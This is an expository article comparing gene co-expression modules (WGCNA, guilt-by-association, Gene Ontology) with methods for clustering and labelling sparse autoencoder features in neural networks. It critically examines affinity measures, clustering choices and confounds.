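# Lessons from gene co-expression modules for grouping and labelling the features of neural networks

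## What are gene co-expression modules and model features, and why compare them?

A gene co-expression module is a group of genes whose activity rises and falls together across many biological samples. Biologists have computed these groups since the late 1990s, and they often infer that the genes in a module have related functions in the cell. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now do something similar. They break a network's internal activity down into many units called features, group those that are active at the same time or are similar in some other way, and write a short label for each group.

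Both methods start with a large table of numbers and end with labels in words. The last step, inferring what the members of a group do from the fact that they go together, is the doubtful one, and biologists have had nearly three decades to learn how it fails. Researchers have studied model features for much less time, so it is worth asking which of those failures will recur with features and which of the biologists' checks will still work.

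### Gene expression and co-expression

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA, usually as the first step in making a protein. Biologists call this process gene expression and measure a gene's expression level by the amount of its RNA in a sample. Cells with identical DNA can have very different expression levels. For example, when a yeast cell runs out of glucose, it makes much less RNA from some genes and much more from others. Microarrays and RNA sequencing can each measure the expression of nearly every gene in an organism at once. A microarray is a slide with a spot of DNA for each gene, and matching material from the sample sticks to each spot. RNA sequencing reads and counts the RNA molecules.

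The result is a table with one row per gene and one column per sample, where a sample may be a tissue, a patient or a single time point in an experiment. In *Cluster analysis and display of genome-wide expression patterns*, Eisen, Spellman and colleagues (1998) filled each entry in their table with the gene's level in that sample divided by its level in a reference sample. They took the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so a doubling counts as +1 and a halving as −1.

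Two genes are co-expressed when their rows have a similar shape. Eisen and colleagues measured this with a form of the correlation coefficient. For genes X and Y with log ratios Xᵢ and Yᵢ in sample i,

S(X, Y) = Σ XᵢYᵢ / √(Σ Xᵢ² · Σ Yᵢ²),

which is 1 for rows that move in perfect step and −1 for exact opposites. (The ordinary Pearson correlation first subtracts each row's mean. Here zero already stands for "same as the reference", so they left that step out.) The size of the swings drops out of the score. If one gene reads 0, 1, 2, −1 over four samples and another reads 0, 2, 4, −2, the score is 1, even though the second gene's log ratios are twice as large.

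They applied this to 79 samples of budding yeast, taken while the cells divided, formed spores, ran out of glucose or underwent heat, cold and chemical shocks. The table held the 2,467 genes for which the yeast genome database then listed a function. An algorithm arranged the genes in a tree, placing those with similar rows on neighbouring branches. One branch held 126 genes that the yeast expressed less under stress, and 112 of these encode proteins of the ribosome, which builds proteins. Most of the rest also take part in protein synthesis. Other branches grouped the genes for breaking down sugar, copying DNA, and making the histones around which DNA winds.

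Eisen and colleagues also shuffled a second data set, from human cells, in three different ways and clustered it again as a control. The large blocks of similar genes vanished, so the algorithm had not produced them from noise. But this control doesn't show whether genes in the same block share a function. The evidence for that was the names of the genes in clusters that the researchers had picked as representative. The ribosome is also a favourable case, since its parts are of little use except together. The sugar-processing enzymes are better evidence, because they do related jobs without forming one large complex.

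### Guilt by association and the Gene Ontology

Those 2,467 genes were about 40% of the roughly 6,200 in yeast. Biologists had sequenced the rest but had no recorded function for them. Other organisms were in the same position. *Inferring cellular networks* (Markowetz and Spang, 2007) describes sequencing projects that had identified almost all the genes of several species, whose functions still had to be assigned. When Eisen and colleagues clustered all 6,200 yeast genes, the functional clusters remained, and most of them gained uncharacterised genes. The researchers thought many of these genes probably shared the function of the others in their cluster. They wrote that similarity of expression might be "the easiest available means of making at least provisional attribution of function".

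Biologists call this inference guilt by association. It is appealing because it uses existing data to make guesses about thousands of genes that nobody has studied. Markowetz and Spang state the idea more cautiously than most people who use it, describing co-expression as a hint that the same regulatory regime controls both genes. Inferring shared function from shared control requires a further assumption.

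Testing the inference on a large scale requires a record of known gene functions that a computer can count, and the Gene Ontology (GO) provides one. GO is a curated vocabulary of terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of the cell, in which broad terms such as "immune response" have more specific terms beneath them. Curators read the literature, assign terms to genes and note the kind of evidence for each assignment.

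In *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005) used GO for an early test of this kind. They combined 8,341 microarrays from humans, mice and rats, covering 6,624 genes. For each gene, they listed the 250 genes most strongly co-expressed with it and computed how unlikely it was that so many members of a given GO category would be on that list by chance. This gave every gene a score for each of 902 categories. If guilt by association holds, the genes that curators had placed in a category should score better for it than other genes.

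They mostly did. Wolfe and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member outranks a randomly chosen non-member, and the values centred near 0.7. When they replaced the categories with random sets of genes, or scrambled the network, the values centred on 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The pattern also held across four microarray platforms analysed separately. They concluded that guilt by association has "universal value".

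An AUROC of 0.7 can still leave many false positives, however. Suppose a category has 30 members among the 6,624 genes. On average, 30% of the non-members, nearly 2,000 genes, rank ahead of a true member, so someone who picks candidates from the top of the list may find few real ones. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledged that false positives would limit practical use for many categories. Even a high AUROC may not be specific to one function. Scores for "mitochondrion" identified the genes of oxidative phosphorylation, which takes place in mitochondria, with an AUROC of 0.94. The survey is good evidence that co-expression carries some information about function across most of GO, but much weaker evidence of what any particular gene does. Later critics argued that part of the signal across GO comes from genes with so many annotations that they fit almost any category.

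The practice continued anyway, on larger tables. *Digital expression explorer 2*, which describes a repository of RNA sequencing data, sorts 7,126 yeast genes into ten clusters using 5,808 data sets. It labels each cluster with its over-represented GO terms, such as translation or mitochondrial function. The largest cluster has 3,634 members, about half of all the genes, so a short label seems unlikely to be informative about any one gene in it.

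### Features of neural networks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in this list, or a single artificial neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one thing. A neuron tends to be active for many unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions almost at right angles to one another.

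A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard form. Let x be the list of activations at one token. The encoder computes a value for each feature i,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions dᵢ, one for each feature:

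x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the sum of the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ on the total activity of the features. The penalty pushes most fᵢ to exactly zero, so a few active features have to account for each token. A transcoder is similar, but it reconstructs the output of one part of the network from that part's input.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature in the largest SAE is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, 65% of the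 features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a number that the SAE computes, while a concept is a quality, put into words, that a text may or may not have. The web page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for the company's open models, merges the two in a handy comparison, likening a feature to a detector that lights up for a specific concept. Training yields only the numbers, so somebody has to label each feature afterwards, typically by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The labels Peng and colleagues list range from "Meningitis symptoms" to "Something that ends in 'it'".

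They also review large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting or inducing a concept that the researcher had named beforehand. They argue that SAEs are useful instead for finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about. Eisen and colleagues offered something similar for uncharacterised genes. Finding unanticipated concepts is also the use that depends most on the label being right, because the researcher has no prior idea of the answer to check it against.

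### Why researchers group features

One reason to group features is that nobody can read a million labels, and even the small part of a network involved in a single answer contains many features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to one output and estimate how strongly each influenced the others. After heavy pruning, a graph could still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. In one example, a model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they merged the three into one unit, called a supernode. They grouped features by hand because they had found no automatic method that covered every grouping they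 needed. More recently, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports using a language model to do the grouping.

A concept may also be spread across many features that mean little individually. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously, such as years, colours and temperature, in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. For years, most of their SAEs had some features that were active for years with the same last digit, and others that represented the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features could easily mislabel it. Unlike genes in a co-expression module, features that divide a concept between them may rarely be active together, as with one feature for Monday and another for Thursday.

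Another reason to group features is to compare networks. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) scores networks trained on tissue images by matching their features to genes. An SAE with more features is more likely to produce matches by chance, so the benchmark first sorts each network's features into the same number of groups.

Grouping features soon leads to guilt by association, the inference that members of a group share a function. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that features which often appear in the same supernode have the same functional role, and supports it with example groups, including one for recognising an opening bracket. Eisen and colleagues had the same kind of support for their gene clusters in 1998.

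### How far the correspondence goes

| Gene expression | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Sample | Token or document |
| Expression level | Activation |
| Co-expression | Co-activation |
| Module | Feature group or supernode |
| Gene Ontology term | Label |
| Gene knockout | Ablation (setting a feature to zero) |

The analogy is closer for some rows than for others. People choose which biological samples to collect and may have dozens or thousands of them, whereas tokens come by the million from whatever text is available. The two tables also differ in how full they are. Nearly every gene in the yeast table has a value in nearly every column. In the smallest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 3 features in 10,000 are active at a typical token, so almost every entry is zero.

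The top row leaves out a larger difference between genes and features, which is that features depend on how an SAE is trained. Yeast has about 6,200 genes whether or not anyone clusters them, and two laboratories that study yeast are studying the same ones. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million units for the same layer of a model, so the number of features in that layer depends on the size the trainer chooses. They call the learned units "latents" to avoid confusing them with the features that the model itself is supposed to have. Bhalla and colleagues point out that even at a fixed size, a different random start can produce a different and equally valid set. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in its SAE, but that number would not identify the same feature in another SAE. Feature labels therefore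 do not accumulate as gene annotations have, unless someone first matches the old set of features to the new one.

Experiments are easier to run on a neural network than on a cell. Markowetz and Spang describe three co-expressed genes, X, Y and Z. X may control Y, which controls Z; Y may control both X and Z; or an unseen regulator may control all three. Expression data alone cannot distinguish these cases, but disturbing Y can. Only Z changes in the first case, both X and Z change in the second, and neither changes in the third. A biologist has to run each such test on living cells, whereas an interpretability researcher can change a number in the network and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group of features strongly affected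 the answer "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups contribute to the answer by parallel routes.

Biologists have existing lists of gene functions to compare modules against. Wolfe and colleagues could take 902 categories, look up which genes belonged to each, and count. Nobody has made a comparable list of the functions inside a language model or recorded which features perform them. Networks trained on biological data are a partial exception, because researchers can use biology's lists. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, matched 52.4% of the SAE features of Geneformer, a network trained on gene expression in single cells, to entries in GO and four other databases. Wolfe and colleagues call GO's curation manual and subjective, but GO exists independently of any particular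 clustering, so a module can fail to match it. When someone writes a label after looking at a feature group's own strongest examples, a mismatch is far less likely.

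## How are genes and features sorted into groups?

Eisen and colleagues placed similar genes on neighbouring branches of a tree and then chose which branches to discuss. In most later methods, an algorithm makes more of that choice. These methods score the similarity of every pair of genes or features, turn the scores into a network, and cut the network into groups. Each step has settings, so two researchers with the same data can end up with different groups to label if they choose different settings.

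### Weighted gene co-expression network analysis

The standard tool for genes is weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), which Zhang and Horvath introduced in *A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis* in 2005. Langfelder and Horvath (2008), in *WGCNA*, turned it into a software package. It starts from the table of expression levels, in which xᵢ is the row for gene i, and computes a similarity for each pair of genes from the ordinary Pearson correlation:

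sᵢⱼ = |cor(xᵢ, xⱼ)|.

Because this measure uses the absolute value of the correlation, two genes count as similar even if one always falls when the other rises. Researchers who don't want this can use a signed version, (1 + cor(xᵢ, xⱼ))/2, which gives a pair with a correlation of −0.9 a similarity of only 0.05.

The similarities then become links. A simple rule is to link two genes if sᵢⱼ is above some threshold, but Horvath and Dong (2008), in *Geometric Interpretation of Gene Coexpression Network Analysis*, point out that with a threshold of 0.8 a correlation of 0.799 counts for nothing. WGCNA keeps every pair and raises the similarity to a power:

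aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^β, with β ≥ 1.

The soft threshold raises each correlation to a power, β, to set the strength of the link. With β = 6, a correlation of 0.9 gives a link of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.3 gives a link of 0.0007. Tripling the correlation makes the link 729 times as strong.

A single correlation can be high by accident, so WGCNA also checks whether the two genes have strong links to the same other genes. It does this with the topological overlap, for which *Integration of heterogeneous molecular networks to unravel gene-regulation in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* gives the weighted form:

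tᵢⱼ = (Σᵤ aᵢᵤaᵤⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ).

Here u runs over all the other genes, and kᵢ = Σᵤ aᵢᵤ is the node degree of gene i, the total strength of its links. As a simple example, let every link be either 0 or 1, and suppose two linked genes have five neighbours each, counting one another, and share three. Their overlap is (3 + 1)/(5 + 1 − 1) = 0.8. If the two genes were unlinked but had the same counts, their overlap would be 3/6 = 0.5. The overlap is 0 for unlinked genes with no shared neighbours, and 1 for linked genes when all the other neighbours of one are also neighbours of the other.

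It is unclear how much this step adds. Yip and Horvath (2007), in *Gene network interconnectedness and the generalized topological overlap measure*, tested it on a network of 2,294 fruit fly proteins, 282 of them essential for survival. They took 30 highly connected essential proteins and looked at the ten closest neighbours of each. On average, 59% of these neighbours were also essential, whether they were ranked by direct links or by topological overlap. A variant that also counts neighbours two steps away raised this to 68%, but extending it to three steps lowered it to 58%. The choice of measure also affected the modules found in a yeast co-expression network. The two-step variant put almost all the genes for making proteins into one module, while direct links and the standard overlap each split them between two.

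WGCNA next converts overlap to a distance, dᵢⱼ = 1 − tᵢⱼ, and builds a tree by hierarchical clustering. Each gene starts as its own group. The algorithm merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, and repeats until one group remains. Modules are branches of the tree. The researcher separates them by cutting the tree at a fixed height or with a rule that adapts to the shape of each branch.

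The last step summarises each module by one row of numbers, its module eigengene. This is the first principal component of the module's expression table. If the rows have been standardised, the eigengene of module q is the profile e across the samples that maximises

Σ cor(xᵢ, e)², summed over the genes i in q.

A module's eigengene works like a weighted average of its member genes. The correlation of any gene with the eigengene, cor(xᵢ, E⁽q⁾), measures how strongly that gene belongs to the module, which is useful for genes near the border of two modules. Biologists also correlate eigengenes with traits such as body weight, which requires a few dozen tests instead of the thousands needed to test each gene separately.

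### The power and the scale-free criterion

The power β has a large effect on the result. Zhang and Horvath proposed choosing it so that the reconstructed network looks scale-free, a criterion they call biologically motivated. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k follows a power law, p(k) ∝ k^−γ, so most nodes have few or weak links and a small number of hubs have many. *Integrative network analysis for survival-associated gene-gene interactions across multiple genomic profiles* cites several earlier studies that found this pattern in gene networks. The reasoning is that if real gene networks have this pattern, a good reconstruction should too.

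Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log p(k) = −γ log k + constant. The researcher therefore tries several values of the power β, fits a line to log p(k) against log k for each, and usually chooses the smallest β at which R² reaches about 0.8. Higher powers tend to improve the fit because they shrink toward zero the many weak correlations that give nearly every gene a high degree.

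However, many distributions look fairly straight on logarithmic axes, so a good fit is poor evidence of a power law. *Comparative transcriptomic analysis of dermal wound healing* calls relying on such fits problematic, although the network software it uses also fits such a line. It is also unclear whether real networks are scale-free. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology and society against alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. Only 4% had the strongest possible evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% had the weakest. In *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, just 6% of the networks passed the basic goodness-of-fit test. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, reply that such tests demand an unrealistically pure power law. Under their looser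 definition, scale-free networks are considerably more common. This supports the general claim that real networks are scale-free more than it supports WGCNA, because a researcher who raises β until the line fits has partly produced the pattern by tuning, and the fit is then hardly a discovery about the genes.

Langfelder defends the power on other grounds. In *Theoretical WGCNA Question*, a thread on a support forum for biological software, Brohawn asked why the correlations need to be raised to a power at all if gene networks are naturally scale-free. Langfelder answered that the power suppresses noise. With n samples, two unrelated genes typically have a correlation of about 1/√n by chance, or about 1/7 for 50 samples. With β = 1, 10,000 such correlations would add more than 1,400 to a gene's degree and hide any real link. With β = 6, they add about 0.1. Langfelder therefore generally recommends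 choosing the power by the number of samples. The table in *WGCNA package FAQ*, by Langfelder and Horvath, runs from 9 for fewer than 20 samples down to 6 for more than 40, with twice those values for signed networks.

On this account, the scale-free fit is mainly a check on the data. If the fit stays below 0.8 at every reasonable power, one set of samples probably differs strongly from the rest, for example because it comes from another tissue or was processed on another day.

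The noise argument is the sounder of the two, and it also applies to features. At a million tokens, the typical chance correlation is about 0.001, and by Langfelder's arithmetic, squaring the correlations would be enough to suppress it across 10,000 features. *SGCRNA*, a newer package for gene data, drops the scale-free assumption and groups genes by spectral clustering, a common choice for features too.

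### From joint firings to an affinity

Almost every entry in a table of feature activations is zero, so researchers usually reduce each entry to a yes or no. A feature fires at a position if its activation there is above a cutoff. For features i and j, they count the positions where each fires, nᵢ and nⱼ, and the positions where both do, nᵢⱼ, out of N positions in all. An affinity is a formula that turns these counts into one score for the pair. Three common ones are

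φ = (N nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ) / √(nᵢ(N − nᵢ) nⱼ(N − nⱼ)),

Jaccard = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ),

PMI = log₂(N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢnⱼ)).

The phi coefficient (φ) is the Pearson correlation of two rows of zeros and ones, so it is the closest of the three to the measure used for genes. Jaccard similarity is the number of positions where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of joint firings to the number expected if the features were independent.

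These formulas can disagree badly, as the table shows for three pairs of features over 1,000,000 positions. In the first pair, two rare features fire 100 times each and 50 times together. In the second, two common features fire 200,000 times each and 120,000 times together. In the third, one feature fires 100 times, always where a common feature is also firing, as a feature for one Python command might do with a general feature for code. The table also includes the overlap coefficient, which is nᵢⱼ divided by the smaller of nᵢ and nⱼ.

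| | Two rare features | Two common features | Rare inside common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firings | 100 and 100 | 200,000 and 200,000 | 100 and 200,000 |
| Joint firings | 50 | 120,000 | 100 |
| Expected by chance | 0.01 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.0005 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| PMI | 12.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The first two pairs score equally on phi. The rare pair scores far higher on PMI, because its 50 joint firings are 5,000 times the expected number, while the other pair's 120,000 are only three times the expected number. The third pair has the highest overlap coefficient but a phi close to zero. The choice of measure, made before any clustering algorithm runs, therefore determines which pairs end up in the same group.

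Because PMI favors rare features, it can give a high score to a pair that fires together only by chance. If the two rare features fired together just once, their PMI would still be 6.6, well above that of the common pair. Among 1,000 unrelated features that each fire 100 times, about 5,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs would fire together at least once by chance. A researcher who uses PMI needs a minimum count or a similar safeguard.

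### Cutting the network

Spectral clustering looks for a way to cut the network into k parts that severs little total affinity and leaves no part very small. Finding the best cut exactly would take too long, so the algorithm solves an easier version of the problem. If A is the table of affinities and D is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, it computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each feature k coordinates, in which strongly linked features lie close together. An ordinary clustering method, usually k-means, then sorts the points into k groups around k centres. The researcher has to supply k.

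Leiden community detection works out the number of groups itself. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ/2m], summed over pairs in the same group,

where m is the total weight of the links. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the link expected between two nodes if the network were rewired at random without changing anyone's node degree, so a group raises Q when its members have stronger links than their degrees predict. The algorithm moves single nodes between groups as long as Q rises, splits groups that hold together poorly, collapses each group into one node and starts again. Biologists use it too. *Sparse Contextual Coupling Reshapes Diffusion Geometry in Multilayer Hypergraphs* (2026) applies it to a network of genes and tests the resulting communities for known functions only afterwards.

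Kendiukhov grouped the features of Geneformer by calculating PMI from their firings at 4 million positions and then applying the Leiden algorithm. Each of the 18 layers had 4,608 features, of which 32 were active at a time. The algorithm found 6 to 12 modules per layer, 141 in all, and these included at least 96% of the features that ever fired. Kendiukhov argues that random co-activation would have produced an undifferentiated network. But algorithms that maximise modularity also find communities in random networks, so the existence of modules is only weak evidence that the co-activation isn't random. A typical module has several hundred features, too many for a short label to describe each one.

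### Grouping by decoder direction

A different approach needs no text at all. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and a researcher can group features by the angle between these vectors:

cos θ = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖).

Horvath and Dong note that the correlation between two genes is the cosine of the angle between their rows of expression values, once each row has a mean of zero. This angle compares when the two genes are active across samples. The angle between two features' decoder vectors instead compares what the features contribute when they are active, and it stays the same whatever text the model reads.

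Features for Monday and Thursday may well have similar decoder vectors, though they rarely fire together. Features for a topic and for a punctuation mark can fire together constantly and have unrelated decoder vectors. The sparsity penalty probably makes features with similar decoder vectors even less likely to fire together, because training tends to remove the redundancy of two features adding nearly the same direction at once. Whether two features count as firing together also depends on the length of text considered, since Monday and Thursday are much more likely to appear in the same paragraph than at the same token.

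### Co-activation and geometry in Gemma

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They counted a feature as firing if its activation was above 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks taken from each document. An average of 41 features were active at each token, so a block could contain around 10,000 activations, and features could co-occur with little in common beyond the document's topic.

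Li and colleagues tried five affinities: phi, Jaccard, the overlap coefficient, the Dice score and the simple matching coefficient. The Dice score is 2nᵢⱼ/(nᵢ + nⱼ) and ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which the two features agree, including blocks where neither fires, so two very rare features score close to 1 even if they never fire together. Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to each table of affinities and called the resulting groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

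With two groups and phi as the affinity, the features split into roughly equal halves, one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three groups, the main change was that the English half split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. To label the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block of text. The labels relied on the Pile's record of each document's source, which is information from outside the SAE. All five affinities recovered the code and mathematics group, which suggests that a division this broad does not depend much on the choice of affinity.

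They then tested the link with geometry in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by decoder angle and measured how well the two groupings matched, using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels of the decoder-based groups. Second, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, tested it on a held-out 20% of the features, and compared its accuracy with that of a regression on random directions. Phi gave the best match in both tests. The real results were 954 standard deviations from those with shuffled labels and 74 from those with random directions.

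Those figures show that co-activation and decoder direction are related, but not that the relation is strong. A standard deviation here measures how much the shuffled results vary, and with 16,000 features they hardly vary, so even a weak relation can lie many standard deviations from chance. Suppose two methods each split 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on 64% of them, where chance would give 50%. The mutual information between the groupings is then only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it lies about 900 standard deviations from the shuffled results. Measured by percentage agreement, the same groupings are about 35 standard deviations from chance. Because the number of standard deviations depends heavily on the statistic and the number of features, 954 and 74 can't be compared as measures of strength.

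The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because any dependence between geometry and co-activation is enough to pass it, including one that has little to do with meaning. Even a real, strong division into code and English would be of limited use to someone trying to label one feature among the thousands in each half. Li and colleagues raise the related question of whether single features are the right scale of analysis, or whether groups, or groups of groups, would be more natural.

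### Grouping by token graphs and by circuits

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped features by the pattern of text around their strong activations. They took 2,048 features from an SAE on GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, and ran about 79,000 tokens of template text through it, including code, web addresses, e-mail headers and passages in several languages. For each feature, they drew a graph of the 30 most frequent tokens in the windows of text around its strong activations, and linked two tokens if they appeared together in those windows at least three times. They compared the graphs using a graph kernel, a formula for the similarity of two graphs, which took into account how strongly the tokens were connected but not which tokens they were. They then used k-means clustering to sort the features into ten groups.

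To allow the groups to be scored, each feature was given a type based on its top tokens: symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed. The purity of a grouping is the share of features whose type is the most common one in their group.

| Method | Overall purity | Purity of mainly alphabetic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder angle | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

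Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasise that the graphs produced a mainly alphabetic group and decoder angles produced none. But about three quarters of the features appear to be symbolic, so putting all 2,048 in a single group would also score about 0.754. That would mean the graphs improve on no grouping by about a dozen features. Counting each feature's top tokens did much better, though it had an advantage because the types came from the same tokens. Shuffling the node labels in the graphs even raised the average purity slightly, from 0.757 to 0.768. The researchers describe the method as a complement to token counts, but even that claim seems too strong until someone tests the method with labels that don't come from the tokens.

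Features can also be grouped by how they occur together in a model's computations. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* compresses each of many circuits for similar tasks into supernodes, then clusters features by how often they share a supernode. For the task of continuing a sequence, this produced a group of induction features, which help a model recognise repeated context. Such groups are closer to causal effect than co-activation is, but only an intervention can test that effect.

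### How many groups?

Li and colleagues asked for two or three groups, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues asked for ten, and Kendiukhov found 6 to 12 per layer. These numbers depend largely on the settings. In WGCNA, the number of modules likewise depends on the height of the cut. Langfelder and Horvath called the number of clusters an open research question in 2008 and advised users to check whether their modules persist when the settings change.

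Leiden's resolution γ, which Kendiukhov set to 1.0, controls the size of the groups, so the user still has to make the choice. Merging groups A and B raises modularity if the link weight between them exceeds γK_AK_B/2m, where K_A and K_B are the total degrees of their members. In a network with 2m = 2,000,000, two groups with a total degree of 1,000 each have an expected link weight of 0.5. At γ = 1, a single link of weight 1 between them exceeds this threshold, so merging them raises modularity. At γ = 3, the threshold is 1.5 and they stay separate. The threshold also falls as the network grows, so the same γ can merge small groups in a large SAE that it would have kept separate in a small one.

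Repeating the algorithm can reduce the effect of its randomness. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs Louvain, a predecessor of Leiden, 100 times on a network of language-model components, counts how often each pair falls in the same group, and then clusters the components using those counts. Repetition cannot correct a poor resolution, because it affects every run in the same way.

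Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025), in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, let the data decide more of this. They object that WGCNA tunes its network before it looks for clusters, although the best network for one purpose need not be the best for the other. Their method tries many correlation thresholds τ. At each one it asks how much a grouping shortens the description of the network:

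ΔD(τ) = (D¹(τ) − D*(τ)) / D¹(τ),

where D¹ is the length of the description with everything in one group and D* is the length with the best grouping. They keep the threshold and grouping that save the most. Since describing extra groups takes space, a group has to earn its place. In one simulation with 256 variables, 100 samples and four planted groups, the saving peaked at a threshold of about 0.22.

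In harder simulations with 50 or 100 planted groups, hierarchical clustering found groups even when the data were close to pure noise. The best version of the new method found no structure until there were enough samples, and then recovered the planted groups accurately. On gene expression data from the human brain, Neuman and colleagues also found that the new method's clusters were more coherent and more stable than WGCNA's. A method that can return a single group would be valuable for features, since spectral clustering and k-means always return as many groups as the researcher requests.

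Even a good criterion may not give a single number of groups, because groups can be nested. In Gemma, the features in the English half can reasonably be described as one group or as two, dialogue and scientific papers. Two or three groups may be enough to describe which kinds of document a model is processing, but someone tracing how it completes an acronym needs groups of a few features each, like the three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues merged by hand.

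## What besides shared function makes genes or features active together?

A clustering algorithm groups genes or features that are active together, whatever the reason. They may share a function, but because each sample is a mixture, everything typical of one ingredient also rises and falls with the amount of that ingredient. Laboratory conditions, the topic of a text and the design of an SAE can also make unrelated genes or features correlate. Grouping by co-activation also tends to separate closely related items that are almost never active together, which is mainly a problem for features.

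### Mixtures of cells

Much expression data comes from bulk tissue, which means that a laboratory measures the RNA of all the cells in a piece of tissue at once. A piece of brain contains neurons, several kinds of supporting cells and blood vessels, in proportions that vary from piece to piece. If g(i, c) is the expression of gene i in cell type c, and p(c, s) is the proportion of that cell type in sample s, the measured level is

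x(i, s) = Σ g(i, c) · p(c, s), summed over the cell types c.

Suppose two genes are active only in neurons and have nothing else in common. A sample with 40% neurons has twice as much RNA from each gene as a sample with 20%. The genes' RNA levels correlate perfectly across samples, although neither gene's activity has changed in any cell.

Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020), in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, estimated how much variation in cell-type proportions matters in the human brain. They used bulk samples of cortex from GTEx, a large collection of human tissue data, and chose marker genes for five major types of brain cell. A marker gene is active mainly in one cell type, so its level roughly tracks the proportion of that type in the sample. They used the principal components of the markers' expression to predict the expression of every other gene.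 The model explained a median of 68% of a gene's variance. When they fitted the same model to single nuclei from one type of neuron, where proportions cannot vary, it explained 4% on average. In three sets of blood samples, the medians were 78%, 48% and 43%.

The 68% figure probably overstates the effect of cell proportions, because the markers also respond to anything else that affects many genes at once, such as degraded RNA. If proportions were the main cause, the genes whose expression differs most between cell types should have the most explained variance. They tend to, but the correlation is only 0.28. Noise in the single-nucleus data would also weaken this correlation. Farahbod and Pavlidis had no direct cell counts for their samples, and they accept that complex gene regulation could look like a change in cell composition.

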